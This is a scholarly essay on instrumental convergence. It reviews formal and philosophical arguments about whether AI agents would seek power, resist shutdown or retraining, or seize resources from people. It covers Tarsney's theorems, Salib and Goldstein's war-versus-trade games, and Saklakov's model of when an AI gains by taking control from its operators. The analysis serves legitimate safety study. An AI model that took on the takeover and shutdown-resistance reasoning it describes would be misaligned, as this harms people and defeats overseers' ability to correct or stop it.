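In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin (2024) asks what it means to say that resources "promote" a goal. The natural answer is that they make success more likely, but this leaves the point of comparison unspecified. Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some other action, and that Bostrom's argument becomes less alarming once the comparison is explicit.

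Acquiring an extreme amount of resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but an agent will rarely face that choice. Sharadin notes that society could prevent it by giving every agent, human or artificial, a basic income. A preference for an extreme amount over a moderate one would be dangerous, but many goals don't support it. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million. For someone who wants to be middle-class, the million might be a hindrance.

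Sharadin also considers an alternative view, that promoting a goal means making the world match it more closely. An agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach promotes its goal by counting another grain. Acquiring a million dollars doesn't promote the goal, because the number of grains counted stays the same. Anyone who says the money promotes the goal by making a full count more likely must again specify what that likelihood is being compared with.

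Bostrom's usual examples are open-ended goals, such as calculating digits of pi, with no obvious point at which resources stop being useful. Sharadin replies that having resources is different from pursuing them. He would happily own many millions of dollars, but he'd rather not spend his life pursuing them. Pursuing extreme wealth is harder than pursuing a comfortable income and can fail in worse ways. Gallow makes the same point about becoming a billionaire.

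This distinction matters because the theorems about keeping options open cover little of what an agent must sacrifice to get into a better position. But how much it matters depends on how capable the agent is. A plan that would ruin Sharadin might require little sacrifice or risk from a system that could copy itself a thousand times. Gallow objects that calling a sacrifice small already assumes something about what the agent dislikes. That is true, but time and the risk of failure count against most plans whatever the goal. Sharadin also says nobody has shown that open-ended goals make up most possible goals. That may matter less than it seems, because companies choose their systems' goals, and "increase profits" is more open-ended than "buy a stick of gum".

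The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a more basic objection, that the resource argument implausibly assumes an agent could pursue a goal with superhuman skill yet lack the common sense to see that its plan is absurd. She points out that human intelligence is bound up with emotion, culture and common sense. Thorstad calls a similar complaint the wise fool problem: the agent is wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons not to. But evidence about human minds may not apply to machines, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that it need not. The objection also doesn't apply equally to all the theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that finds the best possible strategy, whereas Turner and Tadepalli's result covers agents that make random mistakes.

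### Randomness and actions that can be undone

On internet forums, the theorems have also met technical objections, mainly that they apply to fewer situations than readers tend to assume. One concerns chance. Suppose the fork leads to B or C on the toss of a coin and the agent has no say in which. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, going to the fork is now worth the average of B and C:

| Reward for A (shutdown) | Rewards for B and C | Fork, if the agent chooses | Fork, if a coin decides |
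|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 2 (shutdown is better) | 1.5 (shutdown is better) |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 3 (fork is better) | 2 (equal) |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 3 (fork is better) | 2.5 (fork is better) |

Each row stands for two of the six assignments. When the agent chooses, four assignments favour the fork and two favour shutdown. When a coin flip decides, two favour the fork, two favour shutdown and two are ties. The fork loses its advantage because an option is valuable to an agent only if the agent can choose it.

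Partial control may be enough to restore the advantage. If the agent reaches the state it wants nine times out of ten, the fork is worth 2.8 in the middle row, and the count is four to two again. But the theorem no longer applies, because it requires outcomes that match exactly after relabelling, and certain shutdown doesn't match a nine-in-ten chance of reaching another state. A commenter argued that the Pac-Man result fails for the same reason if the ghosts move at random. Pac-Man might still avoid the ghosts in that version of the game, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

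Critics also object that the theorems need a choice that commits the agent to something, which reversible actions and loops may not provide. Even where each step is final, the best move may give up options, as it did for the student who went straight to college. For example, a car on a one-way street might have five places to park, the last of which is a scrapyard. If all five are equally likely to be the best, the driver should leave the first place four times out of five, although driving on gives up an option. Turner replied to a similar example that most goals still favour ending up somewhere other than the last state, as four out of five do here. Both points are correct, and Turner agreed that the paper should have explained its conditions more clearly.

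### Turner's second thoughts

In an early online exchange, another researcher told Turner that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all, because the best possible policy for a world like ours would be absurdly complex and no training process would find it. The researcher added that a system may learn goals very different from the reward function its trainers use, and that training might turn out to be good at producing systems that follow rules and bad at producing ones that plan. Turner answered that simple models are a sensible place to start, as when a physicist treats a cow as a sphere.

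He later added a note saying that he had been very wrong to disagree, and that failing to listen had made his work much less useful. He still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about systems that plan using their own goals. But he no longer accepts using optimal policies for a reward function to predict what training will produce. This fits his 2023 remark that the early post was practically irrelevant to alignment.

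Turner has also criticised people who treat instrumental convergence as a fact about the world that holds whatever an AI system is like inside. In his example, a man in a hallway has a few minutes and two one-way doors, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. The building prevents him from having both, but which door he takes depends on him. Similarly, the world may make safe plans harder to find or less likely to succeed, but whether an AI system still pursues them depends on how it chooses plans. Turner thinks that anyone who predicts danger has to say something about how the system chooses, but he does not conclude that advanced AI will be safe.

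### How much defenders need to prove

One reply to the critics is that engineers can't control a system's goals well enough to rely on its scruples. A commenter in the forum discussion *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* writes that nobody has a good technical method for shaping an AI's motivations with "surgical precision", so an AI may end up with desires people didn't want. This is a serious problem for Thorstad's comparison with the old lady, which assumes a good upbringing. But it doesn't fully answer him, because imprecise training might produce the system that overvalues green tea. To show that imprecision leads to catastrophe, a defender has to argue that small errors in a powerful system's values cause large harms. Theorem 3 of the resource-stripping model shows one way this could happen, since a modest shortfall in concern matters a great deal when the gains are enormous.

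Defenders can also say that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a *wide range* of agents would *likely* go to catastrophic lengths, is stronger than their case needs. Carlsmith's Power-Seeking premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways. Suppose companies build twenty different systems, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of having dangerous goals. Most will probably be harmless, but the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Real systems are not independent, because companies use similar methods, and one dangerous system might not get far if the others helped to contain it. Even so, a person could reject Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and still be worried.

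Tarsney, using different mathematics, also finds some truth in the convergence claim but doubts that it can predict much. A small probability is enough to justify concern, but that doesn't show what the probability is. If the theorems don't apply to trained systems, the 5 per cent in the example has to come from somewhere else, such as evidence about how those systems behave.

### The resource-stripping model and the popular story

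Dreamland and the objection about shuffled values don't apply to the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, because it starts with one agent and one utility function instead of counting goals. Thorstad has a different objection to it. He cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds some up every morning, so he isn't surprised that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly. But instrumental convergence was supposed to apply to a wide variety of agents, including those that do care about people.

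Theorem 3 covers agents that care, but Thorstad says it shows only that they make trade-offs. He adds that moving resources from one region to another is often the right thing to do. The argument works only if the trade-offs are large enough to disempower humanity. Philosophers have proposed many ways to block extreme trade-offs, such as limiting how much utility any gain can provide or forbidding certain acts whatever the benefit.

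Thorstad also suggests having the agent estimate the probability that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by that probability or by its square. Suppose ruining the region where people live is worth 1,000 to the agent, with a probability of 0.01, and a harmless act is worth 5, with a probability of 0.99. Multiplying by the probability gives 10 for ruin and about 5 for the harmless act, so the agent chooses ruin. Multiplying by the square gives 0.1 and about 4.9, so the agent chooses the harmless act. But if ruin were worth 100,000, the agent would choose it even after squaring, by 10 to 4.9. Thorstad's stricter version, in which the agent ignores any act below a minimum probability, avoids this weakness. Either version works only if the agent's estimates are accurate, and engineers would still have to find a way to make a trained system follow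 the rule.

The objections affect some versions of the popular story more than others. The indifference version is the most vulnerable, since it assumes an agent with no concern for people, and Thorstad asks why anyone should expect one. Sharadin's distinction between having resources and pursuing them also bears on that version's premise that people's land and energy would be worth the trouble of taking. The rivalry version doesn't rely on a count of possible goals, so Dreamland doesn't affect it, but the bank robbery example does, because needing what someone else has is not enough to make an agent steal it.

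Most of these objections don't apply to the evolutionary version, because it doesn't require AI systems to have goals. Thorstad's objection that the theorems ignore the people who design AI systems does apply, specifically to Hendrycks's premise that competition would stop people from weeding out dangerous systems.

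## A partial defence: when more power serves any goal

Gallow and Thorstad found gaps in the existing arguments for instrumental convergence, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney looked for a better argument that might fill them. He agrees with them that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent goal, but he thinks the idea contains an important truth. His results assume less about an agent's goals and situation than the earlier theorems did.

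### Trees, lotteries and random goals

Tarsney describes an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some forks the agent chooses which branch to take, and at others chance decides. Each path ends in one of finitely many outcomes, and the agent cares only about which one it reaches. A plan for the whole tree therefore amounts to a lottery, which is a list of outcome probabilities, such as a 60 per cent chance of A and 20 per cent each for B and C. The agent can also pick between plans at random, so if it can get two lotteries, it can get any mixture of them. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

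The agent is an expected-utility maximiser with a random utility function. Three conditions on the random draw are meant to capture complete ignorance of what the agent wants:

- Any assignment of utilities is exactly as likely as the same assignment with the outcomes swapped around.
- Every range of possible utility functions has some chance of coming up.
- The agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others, because a system that didn't care what happened would hardly count as an agent.

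Tarsney doesn't need Gallow's assumption that an agent's desires about different outcomes are independent of each other.

Suppose such an agent has to choose between two positions, one of which gives it more power. Power is a convergent goal in the *weak* sense if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other. It is convergent in the *strict* sense if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position than the other, and in the *absolute* sense if it does so with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every random draw that meets the three conditions. Strict convergence is a modest claim, since a 51 per cent chance would be enough.

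### Four definitions of power

Tarsney defines "more power" in four ways and proves a different result for each:

| Definition | One position gives more power than another if… | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | it offers every lottery the other offers, with room to adjust each of them in any direction | Absolute |
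| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after swapping the labels of some outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after swapping the labels of some outcomes | Strict |

To see how inclusion works, suppose one position lets the agent choose between A and B, and a second lets it choose among A, B and C. If no two outcomes tie, C is the agent's favourite a third of the time, and then it takes the second position. Otherwise the two positions are equally good and the agent picks between them at random. It therefore takes the second position two-thirds of the time.

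Interiority requires that more power help the agent whatever it wants. Suppose an agent can try for any one of three outcomes. It has a 50 per cent chance of getting the one it tries for and a 25 per cent chance of each of the others. With more money, those chances would be 80, 10 and 10 per cent. Whichever outcome the agent likes best, the money would make that outcome more likely and the other two less likely, so any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will take it.

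Both definitions are very demanding, as Tarsney acknowledges. Most real choices involve giving something up, so one position rarely offers everything that another does. The permuted definitions relax this requirement by ignoring which outcomes the agent can reach. For example, in the earlier choice between shutdown (A) and a fork leading to B or C, neither branch offers the other's outcomes. But swapping the labels of A and B turns shutdown into one of the fork's two options, so the fork gives more power by permuted inclusion.

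Extra options of this kind don't always attract more agents. In Tarsney's counterexample, one path leads to a single lottery, and the other offers a choice of two:

| Lottery | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First path | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Second path, option 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Second path, option 2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping A and B turns the first path's lottery into option 1, so the second path gives more power. But because C has the same chance in all three lotteries, the decision depends only on whether the agent prefers A or B. Agents that prefer A take the first path, those that prefer B take the second, and a random agent is equally likely to prefer either.

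Permuted interiority excludes cases like this one. Suppose one door gives a 60 per cent chance of A and a 20 per cent chance each of B and C. A second door lets the agent choose between an 80 per cent chance of B, an 80 per cent chance of C and a 40 per cent chance of A. In each case, the other two outcomes are equally likely. An agent that cares only about A takes the first door, while one that cares only about B or only about C takes the second. More agents therefore choose the second door, but not all of them do.

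The results for the permuted definitions depend on swapped utilities being equally likely. This leaves them open to Thorstad's objections to shuffled rewards, including the problem Dreamland illustrated of how to count outcomes. The proofs for inclusion and interiority don't use that condition. Under interiority, the agent takes the more powerful position because of its own values, so what it would have done with different values doesn't matter.

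### Survival, information and resources

Tarsney argues that his simplest definitions cover several of the goals on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. An agent that no longer exists has only one lottery, whatever happens without it. An agent that survives could get much the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives it at least as many options. Free information also never removes an option. Ana could phone the restaurant, ignore the answer and go where she would have gone anyway. I. J. Good published a closely related theorem in 1966, showing that free information never makes an expected-utility maximiser worse off on average.

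Money, energy and computing power seem to fit interiority, the definition with the strongest result, because they aren't tied to a particular goal. A bigger computer might help an agent whether it wants to cure a disease or calculate digits of pi. If a resource raised an agent's chances at whatever it tried, every agent with any preference would want more of it. This is the closest Tarsney comes to the resource-competition story, but he calls the connection "a bit more tenuous" than the others, because assuming that a resource helps with *any* goal is quite an idealisation.

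The assumption can fail in ordinary ways. Interiority can't hold if the agent can already guarantee some outcome, as Sharadin's gum buyer can, since nothing can raise a chance of 100 per cent. Some goals also restrict the means an agent can use. For example, an agent that wants to win a chess match without outside help has no use for a second computer.

### Is the result trivial?

Gallow anticipated an argument of this type. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then power is useful, but only in the sense that birthday candles or the ability to dance the Macarena would be useful if they required no sacrifice. This kind of usefulness doesn't show that superintelligent AI systems will probably seek power, any more than it shows that they will probably collect candles.

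Tarsney quotes the first part of this objection and points out that Gallow was discussing a slightly different notion of power, one that depends on the agent's particular ends. He admits that his first two proofs are elementary but finds them worthwhile because they bring survival, information and perhaps resources under a single result, and because they show that an agent may make a sacrifice or take a risk to gain power.

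Suppose the agent in the money example values the three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. Its expected utility is 0.625 without the money and 0.85 with it. If a failed attempt to get the money would leave it with its worst outcome, the attempt is worthwhile as long as the risk of failure is below about 26 per cent.

This seems a good answer to the comparison with candles. A free candle adds an option that only some agents want, and the rest would risk nothing to get it. But the theorem shows only that every agent would accept some risk for a gain in the interiority sense, and that risk could be tiny. If the money increased the chance of success from 50 to just 51 per cent, the same agent would accept a risk of only about 1 per cent. So Gallow's distinction between what is useful to have and what is worth pursuing still matters.

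Gallow adds that having more options can be a disadvantage, since a longer menu takes more time to choose from and may make other people resentful. In Tarsney's model, these drawbacks would be part of the outcomes. Dinner when the neighbours are resentful is a different outcome from the same dinner when they aren't, so the longer menu would no longer include everything on the shorter one.

### When power doesn't settle the choice

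None of the four definitions of power can rank every pair of positions. Tarsney proves that no definition can do so and still make power a convergent goal, at least without further assumptions about what agents want.

Suppose there are three outcomes and the agent has to choose between two kinds of influence. It can remove one outcome of its choice, which leaves the other two with a chance of 1/2 each. Or it can raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to 3/5, which leaves the other two with 1/5 each.

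| Utilities of the three outcomes | Expected utility of removing one | Expected utility of raising one | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 4/5 | Remove |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 | Raise |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.7 | Remove |

The agent in the top row is happy with anything except one bad outcome, so it most wants protection against that outcome. The agent in the second row likes only one outcome, so it most wants a better chance of getting it. One random draw that meets all three of Tarsney's conditions could nearly always produce agents very like the first, while another could nearly always produce agents very like the second. Without knowing more about the draw, we can't predict which kind of influence a random agent would choose.

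A numerical measure of power doesn't solve the problem. Tarsney considers one that takes every set of outcomes, finds the highest probability the agent could give to that set, and averages the results. By this measure, removing an outcome gives the agent more power (about 0.69) than raising one (0.65), yet the hard-to-please agent still chooses to raise one.

Adding an assumption about the draw does produce a prediction. If each utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, two-thirds of agents will choose to remove an outcome. But that figure depends on the assumption, and someone would have to show that the assumption fits the agents in question. The formula Turner and colleagues use has the same limitation, because it assigns a power to each state only after someone has chosen how to average over reward functions. The critic, Thorstad, is close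 to the partial defender on this point, since he also argues that a prediction of dangerous power-seeking needs substantive assumptions about how an agent learns and is trained.

### Near-absolute power and strong rivals

Power is a better guide to what an agent will do when the agent could get nearly all of it. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever its goal, so there is no need to compare different kinds of influence. Absolute power is an idealisation, but being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be almost as attractive.

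In the money example, the agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 had an expected utility of 0.625 before getting the money, so it would accept up to a 37.5 per cent risk of its worst outcome for a chance at absolute power. The easy-to-please agent might accept no risk, because if it can already remove the one outcome it dislikes, its expected utility is 1 and it has nothing to gain. Tarsney makes an exception for such agents, and for those that would lose a lot by seeking power.

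Carlsmith reaches a similar view in a later essay, where he says he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work. He asks how much an AI system wants the power, how good its alternatives are, how much it dislikes what it would have to do, and how much it fears failing. An employee with a 50/50 chance of stealing $10 million, for example, might be put off by the lying, prison or life on the run, or might like her job. If an AI system could take over the world very easily and in many ways, it would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a method that its scruples allowed. Even a slight preference for power could then be enough to motivate a takeover. If a takeover were difficult, all four questions would matter.

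In a world with many strong parties, no agent can expect anything like absolute power, and pursuing it is risky and may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks convergence might then be little help in predicting what agents will do. This supports Bostrom's caveat about competitors of similar strength. But the number of parties matters less than whether they would restrain one another. Carlsmith points out that a group of AI systems could be in much the same position as a single dominant one if its members could easily coordinate a takeover.

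Cappelen and colleagues write that the force of convergence arguments "remains under investigation", and they suggest strengthening the arguments by assuming more about the conditions in which AI systems will operate. If people constantly destroyed and replaced these systems and frustrated most of their goals, the systems would have more reason to seek power. In Tarsney's terms, the alternative to seeking power would be worse, so a given chance of success would justify a larger risk. The prediction then depends partly on how people treat AI systems, which a theorem about random goals can't establish.

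### Random goals and trained ones

Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble random ones. He allows that these systems' values might predictably make them disinclined to seek power, or be close enough to human values that their power would do no harm. He is also unsure how hard it will be to train undesirable tendencies out of them, and he leaves open the question of when one agent's gain in power means a loss for another.

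His model also assumes that agents care only about outcomes, but an agent might dislike the act of seizing power, however good the result. Tarsney grants that no goal would then be convergent in the absolute sense, because a strong enough aversion could outweigh any gain. He thinks the weaker forms of convergence might still hold, since someone who knew nothing about an agent would have no reason to think it more likely to dislike seizing power than to enjoy it. That is reasonable for a random agent, but developers have good reason to train an aversion to seizing power into their systems and no reason to train in enjoyment of it. The two would be equally likely in a real system only if training had very little effect.

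## Would an AI that wants resources take them from people?

An agent can want more resources without wanting anyone else's. The popular story assumes that an AI that wants resources would take them from people. Most of the theorems don't address this step because they describe a single agent, with no one else to take resources from. Tarsney lists it among the questions his results leave open.

In Tarsney's pizza example, several deferential friends can each have absolute power over the order only because nobody would object to anyone else's choice. If one friend insists on anchovies and another can't stand them, each can get the pizza they want only if the other lacks the power to prevent it. Tarsney thinks power is at least partly rivalrous among agents who want different things and won't defer to each other, so an agent that seeks power will to some extent try to disempower the others.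 He suggests working out formally when disempowering others is a convergent instrumental goal.

Even these friends don't have to fight. The one who wants anchovies could order a second pizza, or offer to buy the drinks in return for choosing the topping. An AI that wanted more resources could likewise look elsewhere or trade instead of taking them from people.

### When trade pays better than force

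In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an AI trades with people only if trade brings in more than force would. They use this condition to answer Mark Waser, who argued in 2008 that intelligent systems would have to become ethical because cooperation helps with almost any goal. They reply that his argument holds only while trade is the easiest way to get things from people, which is reasonable to assume only if the AI isn't much more powerful than the whole human race.

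A law professor and a philosopher, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, give an example that helps to put numbers on the condition. A war between humans and AIs would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 per cent of today's resources to each side. Suppose the AI already holds 30 per cent and could gain the equivalent of another 15 by trading. Trade leaves it with 45, so it trades. Changing the AI's strength or the destructiveness of war can reverse the answer:

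| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed by war | Value of war to the AI | Value of war to people | AI's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40 | 40 | Trade (45) |
| 90% | 20% | 72 | 8 | War |
| 90% | 60% | 36 | 4 | Trade (45) |
| 100% | 20% | 80 | 0 | War |
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 0 | War |

In the second row, people could still avoid war by giving the AI more. War would leave them with 8 on average, so both sides would prefer any division that gave the AI more than 72 and people more than 8 to fighting. In the fourth row, people are certain to lose a war, but they could keep up to 20 because war would destroy that much. In the last row, they have nothing to bargain with.

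Such a bargain also has to last. If the AI's chance of winning is 50 per cent this year and will be 90 per cent next year, it has good reason to reopen the deal. People who expect this have a reason to attack while the odds are even. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

### Looking elsewhere

Benson-Tilsen and Soares reject Frank Tipler's view that abundant resources elsewhere would keep people safe from an AI. They grant that it may be easier to cool computers in space or collect sunlight in the asteroid belt, but they think the Earth would still be worth stripping for resources. By their figures, each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy.

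On those figures, an AI seeking energy would probably gain more from the land than from the living matter on it. Burning that matter would yield only as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and only once. Solar panels on the same land could collect energy for years, though people would still lose their farmland.

Abundance might still protect people for a while, because an AI with a limited number of factories would develop the richest sites first, and Earth might be far down the list. But an AI built on Earth would start with what it could reach, and it would need metal and energy from Earth to get anywhere else. People also depend on its largest nearby source of supplies, the Sun. *On Eating the Sun*, a forum post from January 2025, points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years.

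Yudkowsky argued against the argument from abundance in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, which MIRI republished. He imagines a superintelligent AI surrounding the Sun with a shell of solar collectors. Leaving a hole so that the Earth still got its light would mean giving up about 0.000000045 per cent of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, which he says Arnault would refuse even though he could easily afford it.

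The comparison shows that being able to afford a gift is not a reason to give it. However, it treats all the sunlight as the AI's property from the start. Refusing to give a stranger $77 is different from taking $77 from them, which Arnault presumably doesn't do. That difference would protect the Earth only if the AI respected other people's property or somebody could make it do so.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is also conditional. In the forum discussion *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a reader quotes it as a claim about superintelligences that "don't care about you". The essay is therefore a good answer to anyone who expects abundance alone to save the Earth, but a weaker one to *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, whose argument relies on the AI caring at least slightly about people.

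### A game with and without contracts

Salib and Goldstein make the most detailed case for trade. They begin with present law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. If the system's goals only partly match its owner's, the owner has reason to replace it with one whose goals match better. The system has reason to resist, and governments would probably take the owner's side. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, people and AIs. To attack is to try to disempower the other side for good, which for people includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The payoffs are illustrative:

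| | People attack | People don't attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| AI doesn't attack | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. If people don't attack, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving them alone. So whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true for people. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

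The result depends on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner takes what the loser would have used, that fighting destroys resources, and that it is better to strike than to be struck. They acknowledge that one could model the situation as a different game, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of game to escape.

One might try to escape it by giving AIs a right not to be deleted. In the model, this moves 1,500 from people to an AI that obeys while people exploit it. The AI then gets 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But the arrangement is fragile. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to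 doubt the promise, since people would gain by breaking it.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might design a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers. A court could enforce that deal, but not a promise not to wipe out humanity, because nobody would be left to sue if the AI broke it. The right to property lets the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue stops people from getting its work by threatening to destroy the AI.

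In the model, each completed exchange is worth 3 to each side. An attack can win 5,000 but ends the game, while exchanges can continue. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned more than it could have won by attacking. A side that expects peace then does best by keeping the peace, but a side that expects an attack should still attack, because it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing by continuing to trade. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help here too, by signalling that people intended to cooperate.

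The calculation gives exchanges in the distant future as much weight as exchanges today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But with a constant gain of 3 per exchange, discounting can mean that no number is enough. If each exchange counts for 1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. For trade to be worth more than 5,000, the discount would have to be below 0.06 per cent per exchange, or the gains would have to grow.

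The model also fixes the value of victory at 5,000 while letting the value of trade grow without limit. But a victorious AI could keep producing with its own computers and the land and power stations it had taken. Trade would be better for it in the long run only if people contributed more than the AI could get from the resources they used.

Salib and Goldstein support their case with evidence about human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade can reduce conflict between rival groups, but they are weaker evidence about AI, because neither side in those conflicts could replace the other's workers with copies of itself.

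### What people would have to sell

People could at first sell resources to an AI, but once it owned everything it wanted, they would have only their work to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that this work could remain valuable even if AI systems were better at every task, because people could still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, meaning that they would give up less to do them than AI systems would. J. Storrs Hall made a related argument in 2007, that powerful AI systems would behave ethically in order to gain from trade. The economist Noah Smith has also used comparative advantage to argue that people will still have work in a world of superhuman AI.

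In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour. She could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost fees. Betty takes an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her, even though Alice is faster. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to discover prime numbers might hire people to look after its computers so it could use all its computing power to find primes.

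Whether an AI would take resources from people depends on what it is short of. If it is short of computer chips, it could hire people and pay them in energy or medicines, since people don't need chips to live. If it is short of energy, it competes with people, who need energy too. Salib and Goldstein conclude that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

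Comparative advantage explains why trading can be better for both parties than having nothing to do with each other, but it doesn't show that trading is better than theft. Suppose a village has its own supply of 10 units of energy a day. The villagers do maintenance that would take the AI 3 units a day, and the AI gives them 2 in return. The AI saves 1 unit a day, and the villagers have 2 more than before. But if the AI took over the village's supply and did the maintenance itself, it would gain 10 units a day instead of saving 1. The villagers would still have a comparative advantage, but it would not protect them. They would be safe only if seizing the supply were too difficult or risky, if the AI cared about them, or if it had no use for more energy.

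An AI with too few chips might be in that last position for a time. But it could use its earnings to build chip factories, and then it might lack energy instead. At that point it could gain more by robbing a village that had been worth hiring a few years earlier.

Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AI systems of moderate power, a wide range around human level. They grant that a much stronger system might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. They also oppose giving AIs rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve themselves, because these could upset the balance of power. Their proposal would let AIs grow rich, so they suggest making the rights it grants conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous to people.

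*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that an AI should own the computing resources it needs to exist and its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The paper gives AIs a further reason to respect a contract on these terms, which is that it would protect them from each other as well as from people. This could work if AIs thought that robbing people would make all AIs less secure. But they might respect each other's property while taking people's, as human societies have often done to outsiders.

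### Fighting over the off switch

People might also provoke a conflict by being able to switch the AI off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when an AI would gain by removing that threat. The AI earns one unit of reward at each step while it is running. Under human control, it has a probability *p* of being shut down at each step. It can instead take control, which costs it *C* once and uses up one step, after which it runs safely for ever. It gains by doing so if *C* is less than:

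C* = γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

As before, a higher γ means a more patient agent. The first term is the value of running safely from the next step onwards, and the second is that of staying under human control. With γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, C* is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to take control. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, it would give up only about 3.7. With γ = 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk, it would not take control even if it had to give up nothing.

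Patience therefore favours peace in Salib and Goldstein's game with contracts, because a patient AI values future trade, but it favours conflict in Saklakov's model, because a patient AI has more to lose from being switched off. The AI in Saklakov's model fights only to keep running, not for anyone's land or energy. If the risk of shutdown is zero, C* is −1 however patient the AI is, so it has nothing to gain by taking control.

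The formula also shows how precautions could backfire. If nervous operators raised the risk of shutdown from 1 to 10 per cent per step, the AI with γ = 0.99 would accept a loss of up to about 90 to take control. Saklakov concludes that there can be no stable peace if the AI loses nothing by fighting, because rational people would expect an attack and try to shut it down first.

The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes conflict look more attractive than it might be. If a failed attempt meant immediate shutdown, the AI with γ = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk would need more than a 51 per cent chance of success, even with no other penalty for trying. Saklakov also proves that an aligned AI never attacks, but this result follows from representing alignment as an enormous penalty for attacking and doesn't show how to build such an AI.

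### When the AI cannot lose

Whether an AI would take resources from people depends mainly on how likely it is to win, how much it would lose by fighting, what people can offer it, and how much it values not harming them. A change in any one of these can change its choice. In the war example, an AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning gets 72 from war and 45 from trade. It would still trade if it valued not harming people at more than 27, if people could offer it over 27 more, or if war would destroy more than half of everything. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand" system that, after a takeover, would destroy whatever the AI valued. This would increase the AI's losses from war, but the system could also go off by mistake.

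As an AI became stronger, people would be less and less able to make taking their resources a bad choice for it. They could not deter an attack by a system that was certain to win without much damage, and they could not offer useful work to one that had no need of it. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that cooperation can benefit both sides more than domination would, but that people could no longer enforce an equilibrium once AI surpassed them. Their safety would then depend on whether the AI valued them. If resources were plentiful, the AI would give up less by sparing people, but it would still need a reason to do so if it had any use for what they owned.

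## Do trained AI systems seek resources or power?

Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about machines nobody had built, so they had to argue from principles and imagined cases. Since 2025, researchers have tested their arguments on real systems, mostly language models working as agents, and AI companies have had to explain why some of their agents broke into other people's computers.

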